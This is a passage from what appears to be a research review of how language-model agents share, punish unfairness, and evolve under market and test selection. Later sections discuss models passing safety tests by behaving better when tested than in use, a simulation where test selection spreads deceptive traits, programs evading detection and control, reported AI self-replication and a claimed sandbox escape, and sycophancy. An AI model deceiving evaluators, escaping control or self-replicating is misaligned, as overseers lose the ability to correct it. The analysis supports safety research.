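A longer experiment could test whether models acquire lasting loyalty. Turkish conscripts who had seen heavy fighting remained more hostile decades after they went home. Agents could see many rounds of favouritism followed by many more of equal sharing. Their own favouritism should then fade if it came from conformity and persist if it came from an acquired loyalty. In both experiments, agents would still give up only points that they cannot spend on anything, so researchers would also need to watch agents with real work to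 do and limited resources to share.

### Does even splitting come from post-training?

Post-training can change how models treat outsiders. It reduced hostility in the sentence-completion experiments, and Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues also reduced this kind of bias with further training, including training a model to prefer some answers over others (*Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models*, 2025). But models may learn to write more kindly about outsiders without treating them better. The models Soffer and colleagues tested had all gone through post-training and still discounted what outsiders said.

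Claude Opus 5.5's results are the best hint that post-training can affect behaviour too. The model copied generosity towards the other group more readily than favouritism towards its own, which it should not have done if it only continued patterns. Training that rewards fairness could explain the difference. Astra's and Sonnet's even splits could just as well come from pretraining, because people often write that half is fair.

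Greater ability alone is an unlikely explanation, since GPT-5.6 Terra is far more capable than GPT-4.1 mini but showed more favouritism. No published rule would account for it either. Soffer and colleagues note that developers' documents specify which agents' instructions a model should follow, but give little guidance on how it should treat other agents as peers.

Testing a model before and after post-training would help here too, but Lee left out models without post-training because they could not reliably answer in the required format. Researchers could instead show such a model a log that ends just before the next allocation and measure the probability it assigns to each possible split. If the preference for equal splits appeared only after post-training, it would still be unclear whether the developers had intended it or had produced it by rewarding agreeable answers in general.

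## Do language models share fairly and punish unfairness?

An agent that splits points between two other players loses nothing by being fair. In the dictator game, it splits money between itself and a stranger, so the more it gives, the less it keeps. People give away about 28% of the money on average, according to the meta-analysis that *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) used as a benchmark. The average share given in Henrich and colleagues' 15 populations ranged from 26% to 47%.

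In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had models from four companies play the game 100 times each. They compared models that answer directly with reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering.

| Company and models | Average gift, answering directly | Average gift, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1) | 49.6% | 42.0% |
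| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking) | 47.3% | 29.7% |
| DeepSeek (V3, R1) | 48.8% | 27.6% |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking) | 41.0% | 32.1% |

GPT-4o split the money equally in 99 of its 100 games, which no human population does. Reasoning models gave less, which Li and Shirado call calculated greed, but DeepSeek-R1 still gave almost exactly what people give. The drop was much larger in a public goods game where players had to contribute everything or nothing. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 games and the reasoning model o1 in 20, while Claude fell only from 99 to 93 when it used reasoning.

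In groups of four that played ten rounds, o1 earned more than the GPT-4o players in its group because it benefited from their contributions while contributing less itself. But groups with more o1 players earned less overall. The worked example of groups A and B shows the same pattern for non-cooperators.

Newer models vary more. Affonso (2026) tested 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. In the ultimatum game, Anthropic's models offered 40–50% of the money, close to the human average of 40%, and OpenAI's newest models offered less. In cooperation games such as the prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time, while GPT-5 Nano, a small model, cooperated 1.5% of the time. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-round versions. Affonso ran the strongest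 models only once against each opponent in each game, so the figures for individual models are rough. Chen's agents, some of which ran on still newer models, also varied widely in how many points they kept for themselves.

### Generosity without stakes

Someone in the 15 populations who gave away half the stake lost half a day's wage, but a model loses nothing by writing that it gives away half, because it cannot spend the money. Its post-training also probably rewarded considerate answers, which would make generous offers more likely.

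Even one word in the prompt can greatly change how much a model gives. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the small model Llama-3.1-8B gave 46.4% by default, close to the 49.1% it gave when the prompt described it as generous. It gave 22.1% when the prompt described it as selfish.

Some researchers try to give agents a stake in the outcome by assigning them a goal. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) cites a study in which researchers told agents to finish with as many units as possible. Such a game measures how a model weighs an instruction against a norm, which may have little to do with how it would act if it needed the money.

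Reasoning models do keep more for themselves, so the points influence them somewhat. One possible reason is that the game looks like an economics exercise, where the expected answer is to maximise one's own payoff. In support of this, *Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025) found that extra training on economics problems moved a small reasoning model towards the play that game theory predicts, even in games it had not trained on. Li and Shirado's instructions may have had a similar effect. When they had GPT-4o divide its decision into 15 steps, its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33%. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial they included ensuring its self-interest.

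### Punishing on someone else's behalf

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of how people and language models punish unfairness. It covered 796,100 decisions by 4,068 AI agents and 1,159 adults. The agents ran on GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each agent played a real participant and was given that person's age, gender and scores on five psychological tests.

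In each of 60 rounds, one player divided 30 points that two players had earned together. The split was either equal or favoured the divider, from 16:14 up to 20:10. The observer had 10 points and could give up a set number of them, from 0 to 9, to wipe out the divider's earnings, but could not impose a smaller penalty.

People punished more as the split became more unequal, and less as the price of punishing rose. The models punished much more often. The odds that o3-mini would punish were about 12 times as high as people's, and DeepSeek-R1's were about 45 times as high. The models' rate of punishment jumped once the split reached 16:14, then stayed high and fairly flat. The price also affected them less, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishing was more expensive.

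Suppose an observer spends 9 of 10 points to punish a 16:14 split. The divider, who took one point more than half, loses all 16, and the recipient gains nothing.

Participants usually reported their feelings as numbers from −100 to 100 before choosing. When Liu and colleagues removed this step, people and models both punished less. The effect was larger in three of the four models than in people, and about the same in o3-mini. Liu and colleagues conclude that models use something like emotion to make decisions, and that the result rules out the models merely repeating a pattern from their training text. The second conclusion does not follow. Angry people in stories and news reports often go on to punish someone, so a model that has just written −80 for its feelings is more likely to continue with a punishment. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that inducing sadness also made reasoning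 models give more in the dictator game, a change in the same direction as in people.

Other tests suggest that strict punishment is common but not universal:

- **The same game with other models.** Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, used models including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. They reported that the agents responded to both the degree of unfairness and the price.
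- **Reasoning.** In Li and Shirado's third-party game, GPT-4o punished in 98 of 100 trials and o1 in 59. Reasoning also reduced punishment in Google's models, from 100 to 81. It increased punishment in DeepSeek's, from 95 to 100, and in Anthropic's.
- **Sharing with someone who has behaved badly.** In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), participants could share 30 cents with one of two kinds of person, one of which people tended to judge harshly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet always gave that kind nothing and always gave the other 15 cents. The median person did the same, but individual people varied.

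Affonso's repeated games offer indirect evidence about models from 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner had cheated. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 62.8% and 0.4%. The evidence is indirect because a player who stops cooperating with a cheat also protects itself, whereas an observer who pays to punish a 16:14 split protects nobody in that round.

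### Why models punish in one game and reward in another

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, seem to have found the opposite. They adapted Gürerk and colleagues' public goods experiment, in which players could join a group with sanctions. Seven agents played 15 rounds. Each round, members of the group with sanctions had 20 extra tokens, which they could keep or spend on one another. Each token spent on a reward gave another member one token, and each token spent on punishment took three tokens from another member.

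People in the original experiment used 1.66 punishments for every reward. Every model used more rewards than punishments, ranging from 0.00 punishments per reward for GPT-4o to 0.88 for o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting. Llama-3.3-70B still cooperated about as much as people did, contributing 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average compared with their 18.3, but the reasoning model o1-mini contributed only 5.4.

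GPT-4o almost always punished in Li and Shirado's third-party game but hardly ever did here, and DeepSeek-V3 punished heavily in *Outraged AI* but used only 0.05 punishments per reward here, so testing different models cannot explain the conflict. The games differ in several ways.

| | *Outraged AI* | *Corrupted by Reasoning* |
|---|---|---|
| **Possible responses** | Punish or accept | Reward, punish or do neither |
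| **Size of the penalty** | Everything the divider has | 3 tokens for each token spent |
| **Relationship** | Strangers who meet once | Players in the same experiment for 15 rounds |
| **Unfair behaviour** | Five of the six possible splits | Rare, except among some reasoning models |

An observer who can only punish or accept a split can object only by punishing. A player who can also give rewards can leave free-riders worse off than contributors without harming anyone, by rewarding the contributors. A reward moves a token from one member to another, so the group's total stays the same, whereas each token spent on punishment reduces the total by four, one from the punisher and three from the target.

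The agents also had less free-riding to punish. No agent running on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 or Llama ever contributed 5 tokens or fewer, whereas free-riding among the human players faded only towards the end. Part of the difference in ratios may therefore reflect how the other players behaved.

Bin Tareaf ran a public goods game in which small open models could punish but not reward other players, and the typical model paid to punish in 97% of its runs. Yet the option to punish lowered final contributions in four of the nine models for which Bin Tareaf could make the comparison. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment.

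*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports a similar reversal. The option to punish raised people's last-round contributions by about 12 tokens and lowered the models' by between 0.25 and 2.32. Agents that contributed more received more punishment, which resembles the antisocial punishment that Herrmann and colleagues found in Athens and Muscat. But revenge is an unlikely cause, because agents were hardly more likely to punish in the round after they were punished.

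A change to the third-party game would test whether models punish only because they have no better option. Observers could choose between punishing the divider, compensating the recipient and doing nothing, with punishment and compensation costing them the same amount. If models prefer rewards and repair to punishment, most of them should choose compensation.

### Which people do the models resemble?

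Equal division is closest to the norms of large market societies, whose members gave the most to strangers in games run by Henrich and colleagues. Readiness to punish also fits the largest communities, where the same researchers expect even a strict threshold for punishing to be typical.

Models punish unfairness more uniformly than people do. People in the same community disagree about what deserves punishment, and the adults in *Outraged AI* punished less when it cost them more. No human population that researchers have measured punishes nearly every small inequality at nearly any cost.

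GPT-4o also differs from people in how rarely it punishes on its own behalf. It punished in only 13 of 100 games when it was the victim, compared with 98 of 100 when someone else was. In the ultimatum game, it would accept a tenth of the money on average, an offer that most American adults refuse. Training an assistant to be undemanding could produce this pattern, but not all models show it. Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 punished on their own behalf in at least 90 of 100 games.

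### Inheritance, recall or post-training

A model could have inherited equal sharing and the punishment of unfairness from the many ways people write about both. It could also have memorised the experiments. Textbooks report that people share money and reject low offers, so a model that recognises the game can repeat the textbook answer. Or post-training may have produced the behaviour by rewarding answers that sound fair.

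Models may repeat known results of these games instead of responding to the payoffs. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues told agents in the prompt that they were in "a public goods game", and *In Search of Machine Normativity* warns that models probably recognise such wording from their training data. Bin Tareaf tested for recall by changing the ultimatum game so that a responder who refused received 40 of the 100 points. A responder who follows the payoffs should refuse any offer below 40, while one who repeats the textbook result should refuse only offers below about a third of the points.

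Of 12 models, only the one trained to reason set its threshold correctly. Qwen3-32B fitted the recall explanation best, because it refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37. Most of the others fitted neither explanation. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even taking 10 points when it could have had 40. These were small models, and some of their choices were close to arbitrary. For example, in another game, reversing the order of the two options lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

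Zhang and colleagues' study of Llama offers evidence that the model does not rely on a separate memorised answer for each game. They measured the difference in the model's internal activity between the generous and selfish prompts, then added that difference to its activity while it played under a neutral prompt. The model then gave more in the dictator game, raised both its offers and the minimum it would accept in the ultimatum game, and contributed more in the public goods game. Its answers to three reasoning puzzles hardly changed. If the model had memorised a result for each game, one adjustment would be unlikely to change its behaviour in all of them. The experiment does not show whether this general tendency came from pretraining or post-training.

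Several results suggest that post-training matters:

- Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of models before and after post-training. The post-trained versions were usually better at predicting people's choices in one-round textbook games. In games with many rounds, where people bluff and retaliate, the earlier versions won 213 of 235 comparisons. Post-training seems to move models towards what people approve of and away from what they do, although this study measured prediction and not the models' own play.
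- Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across successive small OpenAI models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's. Companies probably pretrain on broadly similar text, so later training is a plausible cause.
- *Social Priors* (2026) reports an experiment with a trust game, in which one player sends money in the hope that the other will return some of it. The open model OLMo sent a stranger $2.30 at first, $3.40 after training on prosocial behaviour and $1.10 after training on antisocial behaviour.

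Further training may not remove a norm. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), a version of GPT-4o trained to be self-interested still proposed an equal split in every ultimatum game. This may reflect the norm, or a prediction that the other player would refuse anything less.

To separate the three explanations, researchers could test one model at several stages of training, including a version whose post-training contained no examples about sharing or punishment. Each version would play the usual games and the same games in disguise. For example, two delivery firms might divide a bonus while a third firm decides whether to give up some of its own money to fine one of them. They could measure the probability of each choice, as Shapira and colleagues did.

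| Explanation | After pretraining only | In disguise | Without the post-training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | Norm present | Norm remains | Norm remains |
| Recall | Norm present | Norm weakens | Norm remains in familiar games |
| Post-training | Norm weak or absent | Norm remains | Norm weakens |

Pretraining and post-training may contribute differently to different norms. For instance, pretraining could supply the idea that an equal split is fair, and post-training could turn that idea into a rule that a model follows no matter how much it gives up.

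### What people expect of a model that divides their money

People may want a model to behave differently from a person. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 2,658 people in the United Kingdom and the United States to rate choices in two games. Participants earned a bonus if their rating matched the most common one, so the study measures what people think their society approves of, rather than what they would endorse on reflection.

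British participants rated how appropriate it was to choose each of 11 ways of dividing £10 in the dictator game. Some rated a person's choices, and others rated those of a model that a person had asked to decide for them. Both groups rated an equal split as the most appropriate. But 8 of the 11 splits, including the equal one, got lower ratings when a model chose them. Participants seem to apply the same norm to models but to be less comfortable with a model making the decision.

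American participants who judged refusals in the ultimatum game found it as acceptable for a model to refuse an offer on someone's behalf as for a person to refuse it. They also found it more acceptable to refuse an offer from a model than from a person, but the difference was statistically significant only when the offer was more than half.

People therefore seem willing to let a model enforce fairness for its user. But refusing a bad offer is a mild form of enforcement, and the user is the one who was treated unfairly. Participants did not rate a model that spends its user's money to punish a stranger for taking 16 points out of 30.

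## Are deployed AI systems under selection?

A customer who dislikes how an AI agent spends their money can switch to another. If enough customers switch, the developer may drop the first agent and base its next ones on whatever sold better. That would be selection among AI systems, in which variants that do better in use leave more copies, so their traits become common. Human norms may have spread in a similar way, without anyone judging them good.

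### Lewontin's three conditions

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970 what natural selection requires, and Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, apply his three conditions to AI. These are the conditions for norms to spread through group competition, in a more general form: members of a population differ (variation), the differences affect how many copies each leaves (differential copying), and copies resemble their originals (heredity). They can hold for anything that people or programs copy. A deployed AI system contains at least four such things:

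- the model's weights, which are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and through them the models that developers build next
- the system prompt, the standing instructions that a business gives a model before any user writes to it
- the agent set-up, meaning the tools, memory and surrounding code that let a model carry out tasks
- the model's outputs, if they end up in the training data of later models

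| | Where variants come from | What the next version inherits | Who selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | New training runs and fine-tuning | Weights, data or design | Developers, guided by tests and sales |
| **System prompts** | People or models rewrite them | The wording | Businesses that deploy the model |
| **Agent set-ups** | People or agents change the code | Code and templates | Businesses, hobbyists, and agents that choose other agents |
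| **Outputs** | Every answer differs | Some of the content and style | Users who publish them and developers who filter data |

System prompts fit the conditions best. Anyone can copy one exactly or change it in a minute, and a single business meets all three conditions when it tries two versions and keeps the one that sells more.

Model weights also fit the conditions for selection, but less neatly. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) counts fine-tuning an earlier model, or reusing its data or design, as inheritance. Models that score well on benchmarks attract more users and so have more descendants. But a leading developer releases only a few models at a time and makes many deliberate decisions about each, so its models form a very small, closely supervised population. Models with openly published weights form a larger population because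 anyone can modify and republish them.

Programs already do some of the work of changing and selecting agent set-ups. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* discusses the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system that keeps an archive of coding agents. The system picks an agent, has a language model write a changed version, and tests that version on programming tasks. Agents that do well are more likely to be picked for further changes. Boudry points out that people still decide what counts as success, because they chose the tests.

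Heredity is weakest for outputs. Models' text enters later training data, and it also affects that data by influencing people's behaviour, as Han, Leibo and colleagues note in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026). But each answer is mixed with an enormous amount of other text, so no single answer can be identified as a later model's parent.

Boudry and Friederich argue that a process can meet the three conditions and still be only marginally Darwinian. In textbook cases, variation is small and undirected, and offspring inherit only from their parents. AI developers borrow ideas from their rivals, so a system can inherit from several lineages. They also redesign large parts of a system at once, because they have some idea of what a change will do. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, expects variation to remain strongly directed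 even when AI systems design their own successors. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes selection among existing variants from passing on improvements that a system has learned and from letting agents decide where to search for improvements.

A trait can become common among AI systems without outcompeting anything, because developers may have designed it in or copied it from one another. Researchers who study human norms can likewise have difficulty telling whether a norm spread through competition or deliberate choice.

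### Wild animals or domestic ones?

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition would favour selfish AI. As Boudry and Friederich summarise the argument, AI systems already meet Lewontin's conditions, and natural selection usually produces creatures that put their own survival and reproduction first. Altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as between relatives or partners who can return favours. Hendrycks doubts that such circumstances will hold between people and far more capable AI systems, so he expects the most selfish and dominant systems to win. "Selfish" here refers to a trait's effect on its own spread, and a system could have such traits without wanting anything.

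*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, makes a more conditional argument. It distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment without anyone directing it. One example of the second is Tierra, a closed digital world where small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites and deception appeared there without anyone designing them. Müller and colleagues think AI research is moving towards the ecosystem scenario.

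They also warn that imperfect control breeds resistance to control, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. Suppose that one in a thousand copies of a spreading program can evade detection, and that defenders delete 99% of the rest in each sweep. If the evaders pass the ability on, their share rises from 0.1% to 9% after one sweep and 91% after two. Antibiotics select for resistant bacteria in the same way.

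Boudry and Friederich reply that today's AI systems resemble dogs more than wolves. Human Progress explains that a species is domesticated if people control its reproduction. Dog breeders have used that control to remove aggression. Companies, customers and regulators likewise want AI that is obedient and helpful, so fierce competition between developers should make AI more obedient. Heylighen (2026) agrees in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. Animals evolved a drive for dominance because they had to compete for food and mates, whereas users keep a technology if it is useful to them. Heylighen therefore expects AI to be submissive, even sycophantic, and thinks the greater danger is a chatbot that encourages a disturbed person's delusions.

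Müller and colleagues object that farmers bred animals for traits such as fur colour and milk, which don't affect whether people can control them, whereas developers breed AI for intelligence, which does. Boudry answers that chess programs have improved for decades without becoming harder to control. This is a good answer to the view that ability brings a desire for power. But a chess program can only move pieces, while an agent that writes code and uses the internet could do real damage by following an ordinary instruction too zealously, so its ability matters even if it has no such desire.

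The two sides also disagree about what happens when many people do the selecting. Müller and colleagues point out that users, hobbyists and criminals can all modify open models, and that online platforms may favour whatever holds attention or evades filters, even if the original developer selected for docility. Boudry replies that thousands of independent farmers and dog owners were still breeders, and that their varied tastes produced many kinds of dog instead of a single fierce one. If someone breeds an AI for fraud, the harm it does comes from that person's intentions, though this doesn't make it any less harmful to the victims.

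Both sides agree that AI systems reproducing without human supervision would be dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He thinks such agents may eventually escape, but he expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, rather than the end of humanity. The domestication argument describes current AI systems better than Hendrycks's does, because people still decide which ones to copy. The domestication argument's weakness is that breeders can select only for traits they notice.

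### Traits that buyers cannot see

Suppose a company uses an AI system to write market reports. The company can see the price, the speed and how confident each report sounds, but it rarely learns whether the figures were right. It will tend to keep a cheap system that sounds confident and drop a slower one that states its uncertainty, so it selects for apparent accuracy even though it wants real accuracy. Heylighen's argument has the same problem, because users keep an AI system that satisfies them, which isn't always useful to them, as Heylighen's own example of sycophancy illustrates.

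Developers test their models far more thoroughly than most customers could, but they have a version of the same problem. Müller and colleagues argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that developers can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour, so tests may miss rare and catastrophic failures. If a model fails dangerously once in 10,000 uses, 1,000 test runs will miss the failure about 90% of the time, but a million uses will produce about 100 failures.

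Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that selecting AI systems by their outward behaviour carries some risk, but notes that dog breeders also selected by outward traits for thousands of years without knowing about genes. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a dog shows its bad temper in the same setting where it will live, whereas tests of a model may not resemble its later use, and the model may recognise that it is being tested.

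Boudry also argues that models do not deceive anyone in the biological sense, because their future spread does not depend on whether a deception succeeds. That is true of most conversations, but not of a safety test that helps a developer decide whether to release a model or build on it. A model that passes by behaving better in tests than in use will have more successors than one that fails because it behaves the same in both, whether or not it aims to.

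### A simulation of selection by tests

Eicher simulated this kind of selection in April 2026 without using language models. Each simulated model is a collection of "beliefs", and each belief has two numbers, one for its true value to the world and one for the impression it makes on an alignment test. A belief is deceptive if its true value is negative but it makes a good impression. Models with higher test scores leave more copies in the next generation.

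In the simplest version, the starting share of deceptive beliefs depends only on ρ, the correlation between impression and true value:

share = 1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

If the test provides no information about true value (ρ = 0), 25% of beliefs are deceptive. The share falls to 17% when ρ is 0.5, 10% when it is 0.8, and zero when it is 1.

With an uninformative test, selection raised the deceptive share from 25% to about 35%. This happened because selection removes beliefs that make a bad impression, and half of the others are harmful, so the deceptive share moves from a quarter towards a half. With a perfect test, no deceptive beliefs survived.

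In a more elaborate version, beliefs came from benign, neutral and deceptive clusters. When the deceptive cluster supplied only a tenth of the beliefs, 32% of the final population's beliefs were deceptive. Part of the increase probably comes from the way Eicher counts. A belief from the neutral cluster also counts as deceptive if its value is slightly below zero and its impression is good, so the starting share was probably above a tenth.

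Eicher then let beliefs mutate to represent changes between generations, such as fine-tuning. Under strong selection, mutation raised the average test score from 0.70 to 0.96. But among models whose beliefs mutated, stronger selection slightly lowered true value even as it improved test scores.

Eicher compared several remedies with a baseline:

- Making the test a better guide to true value reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but it also lowered test scores. Eicher treats lower scores as an economic loss.
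- Replacing old questions with ones aimed at common deceptive beliefs lowered true value.
- Doing both, with mutation, reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value while leaving scores about the same.

Eicher did not test the remedies in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three are needed. The simulation also assumes that harmful beliefs affect a model's success only through the test. Real developers would probably withdraw a model that caused obvious harm, so the results apply best to harm that nobody traces back to the model.

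### A market of twenty agents

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with real language models. In each market, 20 agents sold answers to arithmetic problems. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. Each round, every agent got the same problem, which was to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other.

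Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In one market, they paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, there was no fine, but agents paid 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the market. A new agent replaced it, and Claude wrote the new agent's prompt by revising that of one of the five most profitable survivors.

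At first, agents answered 37% of problems correctly and lost money in both markets. In the market that fined errors, they needed to answer 80% correctly to break even, and they lost about 215 units a round on average. In the market that charged for tokens, they wrote about 309 tokens and earned 100 units, so a typical agent would have gone bankrupt in the fifth round.

Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral version without payments or bankruptcies, in which they replaced two agents at random each round. They ran each version ten times for 25 rounds.

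| | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Original agents with surviving descendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Errors fined** | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 of 20 |
| **Tokens charged** | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 of 20 |
| **Neutral** | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 of 20 |

The collapse in accuracy is the most important result, because no payment in the token market depended on it. Accuracy and length are correlated traits, which tend to change together because they share a cause. A breeder who always picks the shortest dogs, for example, will also end up with lighter ones. Pilgrim and colleagues had switched off the model's extended thinking, so an agent had to write out its working to get a hard multiplication right, and agents that wrote less made more mistakes. In the terms of the Price equation, accuracy fell because it covaried with length,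 while success covaried with brevity.

The correlation between an agent's accuracy and the number of tokens it used was 0.82 overall and 0.78 in the neutral runs. Selection therefore did not create the link, although it did shift the population's accuracy and token use together.

The neutral runs were necessary because Claude might have improved the prompts just by rewriting them. Accuracy rose in those runs from 38% to 67%. The increase was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, but rewriting could account for about half of the improvement in the market with fines. Final accuracy in that market was still significantly higher than in the neutral runs (94% against 67%), but token use was not. The token market provides stronger evidence of selection, because accuracy fell even though rewriting seemed to raise it. In eight of the ten token runs, all the agents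 left at the end descended from one original agent.

The agents could not have been scheming, because they were not told how the market paid them or that they could go bankrupt, and they had no feedback or memory of earlier rounds. The model that rewrote the prompts was not told about the payments either. Yet prompts in the last rounds of the token market contained lines such as "Silence is mandatory", while those in the market with fines included instructions to double-check calculations. An agent prompted to stay silent was following its instructions, which were there because agents with similar instructions had survived.

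This result supports part of each side's case. As Boudry and Heylighen would expect, no agent sought power or resisted control. The market also produced exactly the trait that buyers paid for. But the agents that survived were cheap, obedient and nearly useless, so selecting for a trait that buyers like doesn't guarantee that they will like the agents' other traits. Pilgrim and colleagues say the outcome resembles the selfishness Hendrycks described, though no agent pursued its own interest. Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao also warn about evolving AI in their 2026 paper, *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous*, and the token market is at least one case of harm without selfishness.

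Real customers would soon abandon a calculator that is wrong nine times out of ten, but how soon depends on how many errors they notice. Suppose a market charged agents one unit per token and fined them 500 units for each error the buyer noticed. Using the averages from the last rounds, an accurate agent would write 283 more tokens per answer than a brief one and make 84 fewer errors in every 100 answers. It would save more in fines than it spent on extra tokens only if buyers noticed more than about two-thirds of errors. Buyers can easily notice that many in arithmetic, but doing so is much harder in legal or medical advice. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing markets that price both accuracy and brevity.

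Pilgrim and colleagues tested only one model on one kind of task, and they adjusted some settings in a pilot. Their agents did not trade or communicate, so the experiment provides no evidence about how agents would come to treat one another. It also belongs to the breeder scenario because people wrote the payment rules, although they did not ask for wrong answers.

### What has happened outside the laboratory

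Some of the conditions for selection are present in ordinary use. Developers build new models from old ones, and businesses keep the prompts and set-ups that work for them. Most of these businesses also pay for tokens or limit their use, which creates pressure towards short answers. Pilgrim and colleagues also cite evidence that training models to win human approval makes them more sycophantic at the expense of accuracy. In that training, human raters select among one model's possible answers rather than among competing models, but the process produces the same kind of side effect.

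Boudry also gives the example of companies retraining models that appear to deceive people. This is domestication, as Boudry says, but it acts only on deception that somebody has caught. If some deception goes unnoticed, retraining could favour deception that is harder to notice, as in Eicher's simulation.

There is much less evidence for the ecosystem scenario. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they broke into computers and copied themselves there. They accept that this ability did not evolve. But it removes one obstacle to uncontrolled evolution, because a system that can copy itself doesn't need a person to do it. A commenter on Boudry's essay says that an agent system running on OpenAI models escaped its sandbox and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Even if this account is accurate, escaped systems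 are under selection only if they meet Lewontin's three conditions.

Neither side in the debate has identified a population of AI systems that reproduces in the open without people choosing what to copy. Neither has offered records showing that a trait caused some deployed systems to be copied more than others. Researchers could look for such a trait on a site where people share agent templates. They would measure the templates' behaviour, then count how often people copied each one, and compare the result with what random copying would produce, as Pilgrim and colleagues did with their neutral runs.

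Regulators would need similar measurements to know when a breeder scenario was turning into an ecosystem. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) therefore propose assessing how capable a deployment is of evolving by examining the whole agent system instead of the model alone. A harmless model could still be part of a system that copies and alters its own prompts, and a test of the model would not detect that.

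## Which norms would competition among AI systems favour?

A company that needs 20 AI agents can rent a team of identical copies of one model or rent agents one at a time from several developers. If buyers keep and copy whatever does well, agents that help their teammates could spread under the first arrangement and die out under the second, even if helping sets the helper back and benefits its teammates by the same amount in both.

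### Agent against agent, team against team

With the payoffs from the earlier example of groups A and B, each agent earns 10, plus 5 times the share of cooperators in its team, minus 1 if it cooperates. Half of all agents cooperate at the start. Cooperation spreads if F_ST, the share of the variation that lies between teams, is greater than the cost divided by the benefit, which here is 1/5, or 0.2.

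| | Teams of copies | Teams of 20 from a mixed market |
|---|---|---|
| F_ST | 1 | about 0.05 |
| Average payoff of cooperators | 14 | 11.6 |
| Average payoff of non-cooperators | 10 | 12.4 |
| Cooperators after one generation | 58.3% | 48.4% |

In a team of copies, either everyone cooperates or nobody does, so no cooperator has a teammate who takes advantage of it. Teams of 20 filled at random from a mixed market differ only by chance, which gives an F_ST of about 1/20. Cooperation would spread among these teams only if its benefit were more than 20 times what the cooperator gives up. Among teams of copies, the benefit only has to be greater than what the cooperator gives up.

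Biologists use a similar condition, Hamilton's rule, for relatives. According to *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018), an altruistic act can spread if relatedness exceeds the ratio of the altruist's loss to the recipient's gain. Copies of one model are perfectly related in this sense.

Which norms competition favours also depends on whether buyers drop individual agents or whole teams. A firm that ranks its agents individually and replaces the worst performers selects within teams, while a firm that cancels whole teams selects between them. In the mathematical model of *Promotion of Cooperation by Selective Group Extinction* (2016), which removes whole losing groups, cooperation needed a benefit-to-cost ratio 50 to 80% lower than in an earlier model of group selection.

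Real teams of copies may be less uniform than this. The agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic market shared a model but behaved differently because their prompts differed. If rival companies rent the same model, their teams have the same weights, so competition between the companies can select only among prompts, tools and ways of organising the work.

Mixed teams, however, may become more uniform than their members' origins suggest. Chen's agents mostly followed the behaviour they saw in a log. Two teams with the same mixture of models could therefore settle on opposite habits, one sharing and the other hoarding, and newcomers to each would adopt the local habit. F_ST would then be near 0 for the models but near 1 for their behaviour. For selection to act on such a habit, though, buyers would have to copy the log or the team's instructions as well as the models, because an agent that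 moves to a new team without them loses the habit.

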